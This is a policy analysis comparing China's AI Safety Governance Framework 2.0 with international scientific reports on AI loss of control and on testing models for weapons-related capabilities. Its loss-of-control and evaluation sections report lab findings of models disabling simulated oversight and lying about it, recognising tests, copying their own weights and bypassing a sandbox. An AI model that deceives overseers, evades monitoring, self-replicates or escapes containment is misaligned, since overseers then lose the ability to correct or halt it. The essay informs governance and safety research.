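# International scientific consensus on AI risk and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

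## The framework, the scientific documents and the ranks of Chinese rules

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese document that classifies the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends measures against them. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes most of China's AI safety standards, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. In roughly the same period, scientists from many countries, including China, published a series of reports and joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI. Both the framework and the scientific documents warn that people might lose control of AI systems and that models might give more people access to weapons knowledge, and both recommend that developers test the strongest models and keep monitoring them after release. This overlap does not show which side had an idea first or whether either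 took it from the other, and the framework's recommendations are not binding rules.

### What Framework 2.0 is

Jiang (2025), in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*, reports that version 2.0 was released in Kunming on 15 September 2025, at the main forum of that year's national cybersecurity week. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services and issues binding rules on AI, guided its development. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the institutes and companies that drafted it. CAC's announcement describes the framework as a "technical document" of TC260, according to the English version in the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

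That label means companies can ignore the framework without breaking a rule, and officials can't fine anyone under it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compare the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, which is also voluntary. They expect Chinese officials to turn their framework into binding standards and rules much faster than American officials would.

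Sheehan and Singer also ask whom TC260 wrote the framework for. Its official English translation and its stated purpose of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal from 2023, suggest a foreign audience. But CAC released it at a domestic event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to a programme of Chinese standards. They conclude that the main readers are Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The audience matters because phrases from international science could be mere courtesy in a document for foreign readers.

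SESEC, a European office in China that follows Chinese standards, counts four parts in both versions of the framework: governance principles, safety risks, technical measures and safety guidelines. Its *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* leaves out a chapter of "comprehensive governance measures", the policy tools for government and industry, which Sheehan and Singer list. The text therefore has more than four chapters, but the four-part description is a fair summary of what the document does.

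The principles are general commitments. Version 1.0 had four, on prudence, agile governance, the joint use of technical and managerial tools, and international openness. Version 2.0 added a fifth, on trustworthy applications and the prevention of loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calling the new version a "major leap" in the logic of governance. The risk chapter lists the risks, and the framework gives at least one technical countermeasure for each.

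The safety guidelines changed the most in form. TC260 wrote the 1.0 guidelines for four groups: developers, service providers, users in key sectors and ordinary users. It arranged the 2.0 guidelines by the stages of a system's life, from research through deployment and operation to use. Version 2.0 also adds a five-level scheme for grading risks and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, neither of which has a counterpart in 1.0.

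Geopolitechs reads all this as a move from a "declaration" to an "instruction manual", and counts more than 30 measures in the new guidelines. "Instruction manual" is generous in places. Flaws in an open-source model can spread to everything built on it, but the only countermeasure is that assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened", with no detail on what to look for. Sheehan and Singer find this countermeasure unsatisfying.

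Version 2.0 is no longer current. TC260 released a third version on 14 September 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua's notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the fifth principle and the overall sequence of chapters and adds a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

### How many risk categories version 1.0 had

Commentators disagree on whether "derivative" risks, meaning indirect effects on society and the environment, are new in version 2.0. According to Geopolitechs, version 1.0 already sorted risks into three types: inherent risks of the technology, risks from its application, and derivative risks. SESEC lists only the first two types in 1.0 and treats derivative risks as a 2025 addition, as does Jiang's longer article.

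The text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) supports SESEC's account. Its chapter on risks has only two headings. "AI's inherent safety risks" lists 13 risks from models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. "Safety risks in AI applications" lists another 13 in the cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical domains. Geopolitechs includes job displacement, the electricity use of data centres and students' loss of creativity among the derivative risks of 1.0, but none of the three is in that text. The nearest passage concerns changes in "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". The most likely explanation is that the newsletter read the later scheme back into the earlier document.

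Version 1.0 already included the extreme risks that interest scientists, but gave them less prominence. The possibility that AI becomes "uncontrollable in the future" was the last of its 13 application risks, in the ethical group, after social discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. Help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons was among the real-world risks. In 2025 the drafters moved the question of control up into the principles and to the start of the new appendix. Because the risk was already listed in 2024, a scientific document from 2025 cannot by itself explain its presence in version 2.0.

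### The scientific documents and the one that governments signed

The four bodies of text that people often group together as "the international consensus" differ in who agreed and in what they agreed on.

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the four texts that governments signed. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union adopted it in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park. The signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. The declaration is political and creates no legal duties. China signed it, so it is the only one of the four texts that the Chinese state endorsed.

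The International AI Safety Report grew out of that summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the first full edition followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD named members of its advisory panel. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes the safety report in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as a synthesis of current knowledge on AI risks and ways to reduce them.

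"Consensus" here means agreement on the state of the evidence, including on where experts disagree. For instance, the contributors recorded widely differing opinions on how likely loss of control is. They made no policy recommendations, and the published text carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it. China named a member of the panel, but this does not amount to endorsing the findings.

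The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities. More than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, and the organisers published the list in May. It covers assessing risk, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of systems after deployment. The agreement concerns which problems deserve work, so a researcher could accept all of it while thinking catastrophe very unlikely. Chinese researchers helped plan the meeting and took part in it. The Chinese government did not endorse the Consensus, but the format did not call for any government to do so.

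The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of small meetings of senior scientists, mostly Chinese and Western, who sign a short statement by name at the end of each meeting. The first took place in England in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the signatories proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. A third statement came from Venice in September 2024. The fourth meeting produced a "Shanghai Consensus" in July 2025, on the sidelines of the World AI Conference. The *Special Edition* of AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, summarises that statement as a call for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design.

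These are the boldest of the texts and have the narrowest base of support. The participants came because they already worried about extreme risks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks. Prominent Chinese scientists signed as individuals, but the Chinese government did not sign.

The Chinese government therefore signed only the vaguest of these documents. The passages specific enough to be recognisable in a Chinese text come from scientists who could not commit the government to anything. A match between the framework and, for example, the Beijing red lines would be informative because no diplomatic promise obliged the drafters to include the shared content.

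### From framework to law

Chinese authorities can put the same sentence about AI into documents of very different force. From weakest to strongest, the relevant ones are a framework, a practice guide, a recommended national standard, a mandatory national standard, a departmental measure, a State Council regulation and a law.

Frameworks and practice guides are both advisory TC260 documents without legal force, but a practice guide covers one task in operational detail. The committee can issue one without going through the approval procedure for a national standard. In September 2025 TC260 released a practice guide on emergency response to AI incidents. AI Safety in China notes that the guide lays procedural groundwork but refers only briefly to frontier risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

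China's national standards are either recommended or mandatory. Recommended standards have numbers beginning with GB/T, and the state encourages companies to adopt them. Mandatory standards have numbers beginning with GB alone, and the Standardization Law prohibits selling products or providing services that fail to meet them. The market regulator (SAMR) and the national standards administration (SAC) issued one recommended standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Mandatory AI standards are rarer. One on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that drafting has begun on another for the safety of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence.

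Legal instruments proper rank above the standards. Ministries and agencies such as CAC issue departmental measures, for example the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services. A ministry can create new obligations only on the basis of a law or an act of the State Council, China's cabinet. Where no higher rule provides for penalties, it can set only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. State Council regulations can go further than these measures. One example is the regulations on network data security, which the State Council issued in September 2024 and which took effect in January 2025. The National People's Congress or its standing committee passes laws.

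A high-ranking rule can demand little. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, the first in a statute of that importance, but AI Safety in China found that it introduced no new legal requirements. A GB standard with a test procedure can constrain a developer much more. Strictly, standards are outside the legal hierarchy, because they get their force from the Standardization Law and from any measures that refer to them. Ranking GB standards below departmental measures is therefore a convention, which reflects their authority but often not how much they constrain developers in practice.

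Policy documents also fall outside the sequence. Outlook India says a May 2026 policy on AI agents, from CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, contains rules that "require" developers to detect and block improper agent behaviour. Officials take such documents seriously and companies read them closely. But a policy usually sets the direction of regulation, and a company does not commit an offence merely by falling short of it.

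Some recommended texts are "quasi-binding", an analyst's term with no standing in Chinese law. They are formally voluntary, but a regulator uses them as the yardstick for a permission that companies need. GB/T 45654-2025 is the clearest case in AI, because developers must assess public generative AI services before registering them with the authorities, and the standard sets out what the assessment covers. Its force is still uneven. In the introductory note to its English translation of the standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions how enforceable the stricter provisions are while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. Framework 2.0 is not quasi-binding in this sense, because no permission depends on it. It can reach companies only through the standards and rules that officials later derive from it.

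### What counts as a trace

Ideas in scientific documents can match those in Chinese documents weakly or strongly. The weakest match is a shared word, which can mean different things in the two documents. The English text of version 1.0 uses "loss of control" for an engineering fault, in which an AI system in finance or traffic fails after misuse or an outside attack. The International AI Safety Report discusses a different scenario, in which AI systems escape human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Version 1.0 also includes that scenario, but in another section and under the word "uncontrollable".

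English wording is also a poor guide because translators vary, so a match or mismatch between two English texts may come from the translation. Sheehan and Singer quote Framework 2.0 as observing that the value of labour "is diminished", while Jiang has "weakened", though both are plainly translating the same Chinese sentence. In version 3.0, TC260's own English contents page lists the same category as "secondary" risks in one line and "derivative" risks in another.

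A shared definition is better evidence, but it is harder to find because some of the central terms had no Chinese definition to compare. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), states that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) for AI. It therefore uses the term's general usage and separates two senses, one in which a thing stops working according to its rules and one in which people lose the ability to steer it. A drafter who writes *shikong* may intend either sense, so readers have to work out which from the surrounding sentence.

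The strongest form is a concrete duty that follows from the idea, one that requires a named party to do something an outsider could check. "Providers must report an incident within a fixed number of hours" would qualify, but "AI should remain under human control" does not. The content of a duty and the rank of the document need to be recorded separately, because a precise instruction in a framework is not binding, and a statute can mention an idea without requiring anyone to act.

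A scientific text can have influenced the framework only if it came first. Many passages of version 2.0 were already in 1.0, so the relevant date is often 9 September 2024, when TC260 published the first version.

| Document | Date | Could it have shaped 1.0? | Could it have shaped 2.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First IDAIS statement | October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
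| IDAIS Beijing statement (red lines) | March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Interim International AI Safety Report | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| IDAIS Venice statement | September 2024 | No, about a week too late | Yes |
| First full International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | No | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| IDAIS Shanghai Consensus | July 2025 | No | Barely, with about seven weeks to spare |
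| Second full International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | No | No |
| New edition of the Singapore Consensus | 2026 | No | No |

A "yes" in the table means only that influence was possible. Chinese drafters and the international report's contributors read many of the same research papers and watched the same models appear, so they could have arrived at the same worry separately. Ideas can also pass from Chinese scientists into an international statement. Dates are more useful for ruling influence out. The two 2026 editions came too late to be sources for Framework 2.0, however close the wording, but both appeared in time for the drafters of version 3.0 to read them.

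## Loss of human control over AI

Scientists had already published a definition of loss of control by September 2025, when Framework 2.0 made preventing it one of its five principles. The scientific definition is hard to compare with the framework's usage because Framework 2.0 applies the phrase to more than one danger.

### The definition of January 2025

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. In a loss of control scenario, one or more general-purpose systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This definition excludes a stolen model that obeys the thief, because someone still controls it. It also excludes ordinary breakdowns, such as a bank's trading program that malfunctions until an engineer restarts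 it an hour later. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) contains nearly the same definition, so the definition was already in some use among researchers before version 2.0 of China's framework came out.

The chapter distinguishes passive from active loss of control. Passive loss of control happens when people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to supervise, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. Competition makes this more likely, since a company that insists on human review may fall behind one that doesn't. Active loss of control happens when the system's own behaviour undermines control, for example by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Researchers have paid much more attention to the active kind, which takes up most of the chapter.

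Active loss of control depends mainly on two things: whether a system has capabilities that would let it undermine human control, and whether it uses them that way. The contributors list ten capabilities that researchers have proposed as relevant:

- acting autonomously over many steps
- deception
- scheming, which means finding ways to reach a goal that evade oversight
- inferring what people believe and want
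- situational awareness, or using information about itself and its circumstances
- persuasion
- copying and adapting itself
- developing AI
- cyberattack
- general research

Nobody knows which combination would be enough. That also depends on the safeguards around a system and what the system can access, such as critical infrastructure.

A system with these abilities might use them against human control because somebody instructed it to. The more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of developers and users. One cause is a badly specified goal. In one study, people had too little time to judge the text summaries that a model wrote, and training on their feedback made the summaries more convincing but less accurate. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from training. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin always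 appeared in the same place, so the system learned to go to that place rather than to look for the coin. A misaligned system might also behave well only while someone is watching.

There is also a theoretical argument that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid interference, because most goals are harder to achieve if an overseer can interfere. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it after someone has switched it off. The contributors report mathematical models that support this reasoning but warn against relying on them. Some assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, which is false, and many depend on a notion of "goals" that nobody can yet observe directly in a general-purpose AI model.

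In January 2025 experts agreed that existing AI systems could not undermine human control to any meaningful extent, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because the harm could be so great. Some thought the harm could extend to human extinction, though the experts also noted that computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

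### What the 2026 edition changed

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) tightened the definition of loss of control in the second edition. Regaining control now has to be "either extremely costly or impossible", whereas the first edition required only that there be no clear path to regaining it. They also added a third condition, the deployment environment, which covers how critical the surrounding processes are, which resources and channels the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot, for example, has fewer opportunities to copy itself than an agent with access to cloud computing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends managing the threat through much the same external factors. Regulators can check these factors, such as permissions and access, without first settling whether a model has goals.

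The list of capabilities shrank from ten to seven, losing AI development, cyberattack and general research. Oversight evasion replaced scheming. The section no longer covers passive loss of control, and related scenarios moved to a separate discussion of human autonomy.

The main change is in the evidence. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Leading models had begun to recognise when someone was testing them, which makes a good test result less reassuring. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server. But in other tests, models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report still judged that systems posed no immediate risk of loss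 of control, and experts remained divided.

Five months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) took a more urgent tone. It describes control-undermining behaviour as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control. It also raises the concern that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to check the oversight itself.

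### One sentence in version 1.0

The earlier warning is a single sentence in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It lists five things AI might do: acquire external resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power, and try to seize control from humans.

The framework's technical countermeasures barely address this warning. Two of them cover the ethical group of risks, to which the warning belongs. One is about preventing discrimination. The other calls for "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" in AI systems for government departments, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety. Such measures might help in any emergency, but the countermeasure does not address systems that replicate themselves or seek power.

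The most useful guidelines are for users in those key sectors, who should ensure that AI operates under human authorisation and remains subject to human control. They should not rely on it completely for decisions, and should record the cases in which people reject an AI decision and analyse the discrepancies. They should also be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. Framework 2.0 does not connect these instructions to the warning about uncontrollable AI, but they address something the scientists worry about. Recording how often people overrule AI is a sensible way to notice that they have stopped doing so, which is how control is lost passively.

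### The warning and the principle in version 2.0

Tsinghua CISS reproduces the corresponding warning from version 2.0 in Chinese and English. Version 2.0 keeps all five items in the same order but adds a trigger before them, "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence". Its heading now refers to the emergence of self-awareness and escape from human control. Jiang describes the warning in his account of derivative risks.

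The English version differs from the Chinese in two ways that affect the comparison with the scientific texts. The Chinese sentence opens with a hedge, *bu paichu* (不排除), "it cannot be ruled out that". Jiang keeps this hedge in his translation, but the English in the glossary has only "may". The Chinese also lists self-awareness as one item among several, while the English splits the list in two and starts the second half with "This could drive AI to seek external power", which makes self-awareness look like a cause of power-seeking. The glossary probably uses TC260's own translation, because its English for a passage on weapons is identical to the English that Sheehan and Singer quote.

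The new principle is broader. It calls for basic norms of trustworthy AI that cover technical safeguards, value alignment and collaborative governance, so that AI stays "always under human control". It also promises to strictly prevent risks "that could threaten the survival and development of humanity". The Chinese version describes these risks as *shikong*, the same word used in the principle's title, but the English version has "uncontrolled risks". Wang Yingchun, the Shanghai researcher who praised the new version, reads the principle as changing the framework's main objective from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

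One of the more practical measures calls for risk assessment in advance, dynamic monitoring and emergency response, to prevent incidents in which AI loses control from occurring or escalating. An incident that a response team can stop from escalating is milder than anything in the scientific definition, which covers only cases where people have no easy way to regain control. The framework therefore seems to cover a wider range of events, from malfunctions upwards.

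### The appendix and the off switch

Under the first item of the trustworthy AI appendix, which Sheehan and Singer quote, AI systems should have "a human control system" at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". According to Jiang, the appendix's principles also include value alignment.

To put human control into practice, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker normally stops a process automatically when it crosses a set limit, and one-click control presumably lets an operator intervene with a single action. Geopolitechs calls these measures kill switches. Version 1.0 names neither mechanism, and its nearest equivalents are emergency controls and the ability to return to an earlier version of a product.

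On shutdown, the framework comes closest to the international report, because the scientists' definition of control includes the ability to halt a system. But the scientists worry that halting may fail. A system that has replicated itself onto other machines keeps running when the first one is shut down, and the framework's own warning lists self-replication. Open-source models pose a similar problem even without misbehaving, since the developer cannot shut down every copy after release.

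A person with the formal right to make the final decision can also still approve whatever the AI system proposes. The 2026 edition of the international report includes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A human control system of the kind the appendix describes would need to address this problem. Version 1.0's instruction to record rejected AI decisions is a better start than a right of final decision alone.

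### Two meanings of one phrase

Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" to describe the spread of dangerous knowledge. One of the risks it lists is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", in which knowledge that governments and laboratories had restricted reaches extremists and terrorists. This can happen even when the AI system does exactly what its user wants.

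The Chinese wording makes the overlap worse. The heading of the weapons risk uses *shikong*, while the heading of the warning about self-aware AI uses *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), "breaking away from human control". The English version uses "loss of control" for both. Someone who searches the Chinese text for *shikong* will find the weapons risk and the new principle but miss the heading closest to the scientists' scenario.

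One measure in Framework 2.0 combines the two meanings of *shikong* (loss of control). Its title refers to building consensus on a joint response to the risks of AI *shikong*, and it calls for tighter control over the end use of AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings, international promotion of the trustworthy AI principles, and regular tests of whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. The end-use controls address misuse by people, while the tests concern the model's own behaviour.

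The drafters may have combined the two dangers because both involve something powerful getting beyond the state's reach. Sheehan and Singer note that for the Communist Party, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's. Still, combining them makes it harder to count the framework's references to loss of control as evidence that an international idea has reached China. The passages on weapons belong with the scientists' work on misuse, which the international report treats as a separate topic.

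### The Tsinghua glossary's definition

Three months after version 2.0 came out, Tsinghua CISS published its glossary entry on loss of control, written by Li Qiang, a scholar of military law at the China University of Political Science and Law. Because there was no established Chinese definition, he based his on the ordinary meaning of *shikong* and the warning in version 2.0. He defines an AI system as out of control if it fails to operate according to human-intended objectives, or if people are "unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention over its operation".

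The gap he describes also existed outside China. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report says there was no standardised terminology for the different loss of control scenarios, although it offers its own definition.

Li's second condition is close to theirs, apart from the requirement that regaining control be difficult. The first is far wider, because Li's "or" means that failing to meet an intended objective is enough, even if the failure is only a chatbot giving a wrong date. The 2026 edition explicitly excludes such cases and treats unintended behaviour in current systems as a problem of reliability. Li also quotes a 2025 Chinese white paper on AI agents, which describes "behavioural loss of control" as an agent leaving its preset course because of a mismatched objective function, a failure in managing resources, or drift. The mismatched objective function corresponds to the scientists'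 problem of a badly specified goal. But the white paper describes the result as unpredictable physical consequences, which suggests a robot or an industrial system more than a model that deceives its developers.

Li's most original suggestion is that two tests from international law, used to decide whether a state controls an armed group, could apply to AI by analogy. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as financing, training or equipping it. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. A company that builds an agent, gives it tools and plans its work would then have overall control, but effective control only of the steps it ordered. People would rarely have effective control of an autonomous agent, since the point of using one is to avoid ordering each step.

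Li's entry could not have influenced version 2.0, but it shows what a careful Chinese reader could learn from the text. He could only call the framework's warning "a useful reference" for a definition, because it describes one scenario.

### How far the texts match

The table compares the main elements of the scientific account with the wording of the two frameworks. For version 2.0, it covers the warning, the principle, the appendix's rule on human control and the related measures.

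| Element | International report (2025 and 2026) | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can halt the system | Part of the definition of control | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control |
| People keep the final decision | Oversight is part of control; over-reliance is a risk | Human authorisation in key sectors | Final authority at critical stages |
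| System replicates itself | Listed capability | In the warning | In the warning |
| System seeks power | Possible result of misalignment | In the warning | In the warning |
| Sudden leap in capability | One of several possible speeds of progress | Not mentioned | In the warning |
| Deception and evasion of oversight | Central | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Regaining control is very hard | Part of the definition | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
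| Self-awareness | Not needed | In the warning | In the warning and its heading |

Final human authority and shutdown are the strongest matches, and version 2.0 pairs them with measures a developer could implement. Both ideas are old and general. Engineers put emergency stops on machines long before anyone worried about AI, so including these ideas doesn't show that the drafters had read the international report. Self-replication is more distinctive. Few people would list it among the risks of software, and the scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 had already made it one of their red lines.

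The framework's most important omissions are deception and evasion of oversight, which in the scientific account explain why loss of control would be hard to notice and reverse. Without them, the framework describes an open contest between AI and humanity for control, which people would presumably see coming. A drafter who expected such a contest would want an emergency switch, but one who expected a system to hide its abilities would also want better tests and protection for the switch.

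Self-awareness is the element most foreign to the scientific texts. It is broader than their term "situational awareness", which means that a model can use information about itself or its circumstances, for example by responding differently when it is being tested. The texts add that their terms describe only a system's outputs and make no assumption about whether it is conscious. The Chinese term, *ziwo yishi* (自我意识), ordinarily means consciousness of oneself. The Chinese heading of the 2.0 warning puts it in quotation marks, perhaps as a sign of distance, though the English heading in the glossary does not. Researchers can measure whether a model recognises a test, but they have no accepted way to measure self-consciousness, so a regulator who waited for it could not tell whether it had appeared.

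Since all five items were already in version 1.0, only scientific texts from before September 2024 could have shaped them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in Science in May 2024, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. Three of its co-authors, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, are at Tsinghua University, which has published a Chinese translation. Chinese policy readers therefore had access to the idea within months of version 1.0, but the paper doesn't explain why self-awareness is among the five items.

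The sudden leap is the only new item in the 2.0 warning. The January 2025 report similarly says that if progress is extremely rapid, capabilities sufficient for loss of control within several years are impossible to rule out. The framework's phrase "it cannot be ruled out" resembles this wording, but the drafters' own experience is a simpler explanation for the addition than borrowing from the report. According to Jiang, the framework's preface attributes the new version to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including high-performance reasoning models, so the drafters had just seen progress outpace their first document.

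### Substance or rhetoric

Framework 2.0 may reflect substantive concern about loss of control, because it raises the risk to a governing principle and supports that principle with an appendix and named mechanisms. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates and writes that it has brought existential risks "into policy considerations". Sheehan and Singer suggest that by discussing risks and countermeasures in technical detail, Beijing may be giving real weight to a concern that had been mostly symbolic. The party also has its own motive for wanting AI under control, so its concern could be sincere even if scientists did not influence it.

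Wang's commentary appeared on CAC's own website, so it is not independent praise. Hong is an influential interpreter, but Sheehan and Singer themselves call such explainers an imperfect proxy for what officials will do.

One reason for scepticism is that the framework's remedies do not match its warning. It describes AI that replicates itself and competes with humanity for control, but recommends switches that depend on the system staying where it is and obeying. The quoted text does not say what counts as an "extreme situation", who decides that one has begun, or how anyone should verify that the switch works. Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the centre of China's binding AI rules. They judge that the party currently gives development more weight than risk, in both words and actions.

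In my view, the sceptics are right about the warning and the optimists are right about some of the measures. The self-awareness passage barely changed in a year and includes no steps for developers to take. Circuit breakers and human decision points are real engineering requirements that would reduce harm from the failures AI systems already have, but they would do much less against a system that evades oversight.

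The sentence on testing could narrow that gap, since a test might reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone needs a switch. Its wording is stronger in English than in Chinese. In the glossary's English, developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for a potential risk of loss of control. The Chinese text does not include the word "required" and says only that developers regularly conduct tests. Neither version names a method or a threshold, or explains what a developer should do with a model that fails.

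## Weapons knowledge and tests for dangerous capabilities

Framework 2.0 and the International AI Safety Report both treat AI help with weapons of mass destruction as a serious danger. To find out how much a given model would help, scientists mainly use frontier capability evaluations, which test the strongest models for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Framework 2.0 puts more weight on keeping sensitive material out of training data than on these tests.

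### How a capability evaluation works

Testers first choose a harmful ability, such as helping someone without laboratory training to produce a dangerous pathogen. They can't ask anyone to make the pathogen, so they use substitutes: exam questions on laboratory technique, written plans that specialists grade, or practical work with a harmless organism that requires similar skills. Each substitute tests only part of the ability. For example, a model might answer every question about a protocol correctly and still be little use to a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying.

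The testers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still be able to provide a great deal of information about them, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal. Testers therefore often use a version without refusal training, give it search and software tools, rewrite their prompts and allow many attempts. If they do this badly, they will underestimate the model's abilities.

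The danger a model adds depends on uplift, the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they achieve without it. A high score on a knowledge test doesn't show uplift, because much of the information is already in libraries and on the internet. Uplift is hard to measure because it requires large trials. In a hypothetical trial with 50 novices in each group, 10% complete a task with only the internet, and 15% complete it with the internet and the model. The standard error of that 5-point difference is about 6.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −8 to +18. The trial could not distinguish a model that raises the success rate by half from one that has no effect. To detect an effect of this size four times out of five, the testers would need nearly 700 people in each group. Comparing the model's scores with those of human experts is easier, but it gives less information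 about what a novice could do with the model's help.

The test result then has to lead to a decision. If nobody has agreed beforehand what a bad result would change, a company under pressure to release can find a reason to go ahead. METR (2025), a US non-profit that tests AI models, published a sample safety framework for developers that draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, the developer analyses a risk, decides whether to accept it, and sets out its safeguards. It also estimates when its models will reach higher risk tiers, which gives it time to prepare.

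Many other safety tests check only a model's outputs. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same model.

| | Output test | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model give harmful answers? | What could the model help someone do if its safeguards failed? |
| Version tested | The one the public will use | Often one without refusals, and with tools |
| Compared with | A list of forbidden content | What people can do without the model |
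| Meaning of a good result | The safeguards held against these prompts | The testers did not find the ability |
| Main weakness | Users find new prompts or remove the safeguards | Testers try too little, or the model recognises the test |

### What the tests can and cannot show

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report described most evaluations as "spot checks" because they test a model in a limited set of situations. These checks can reveal a hazard before release, but they can also miss or exaggerate one because test conditions differ from real use.

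The same edition describes experiments on planning the production of biological weapons, in which a general-purpose AI system sometimes did better than experts with internet access. One company responded by raising its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The contributors added that a real attempt would still need substantial resources and expertise. By the February 2026 edition, several developers had released models with extra safeguards as a precaution. Their tests had not proved that the models were dangerous, but could not rule out that they would help novices make such weapons.

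The 2026 edition reports that models now recognise tests more often and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. If a model produces a sound plan for making a toxin during a test, it can do so elsewhere, whether or not it recognised the test. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or be holding back. Test recognition most undermines tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only under observation will pass them. Tests of knowledge are somewhat more reliable, since testers can train the model on the task and see whether its performance jumps.

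Chinese officials know of a related difficulty, that models can escape their test environments. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026), quotes researchers who found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to stop a model under test from reaching outside systems. Wang Lihong, a senior official at CAC, had called on 1 September 2026 for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems.

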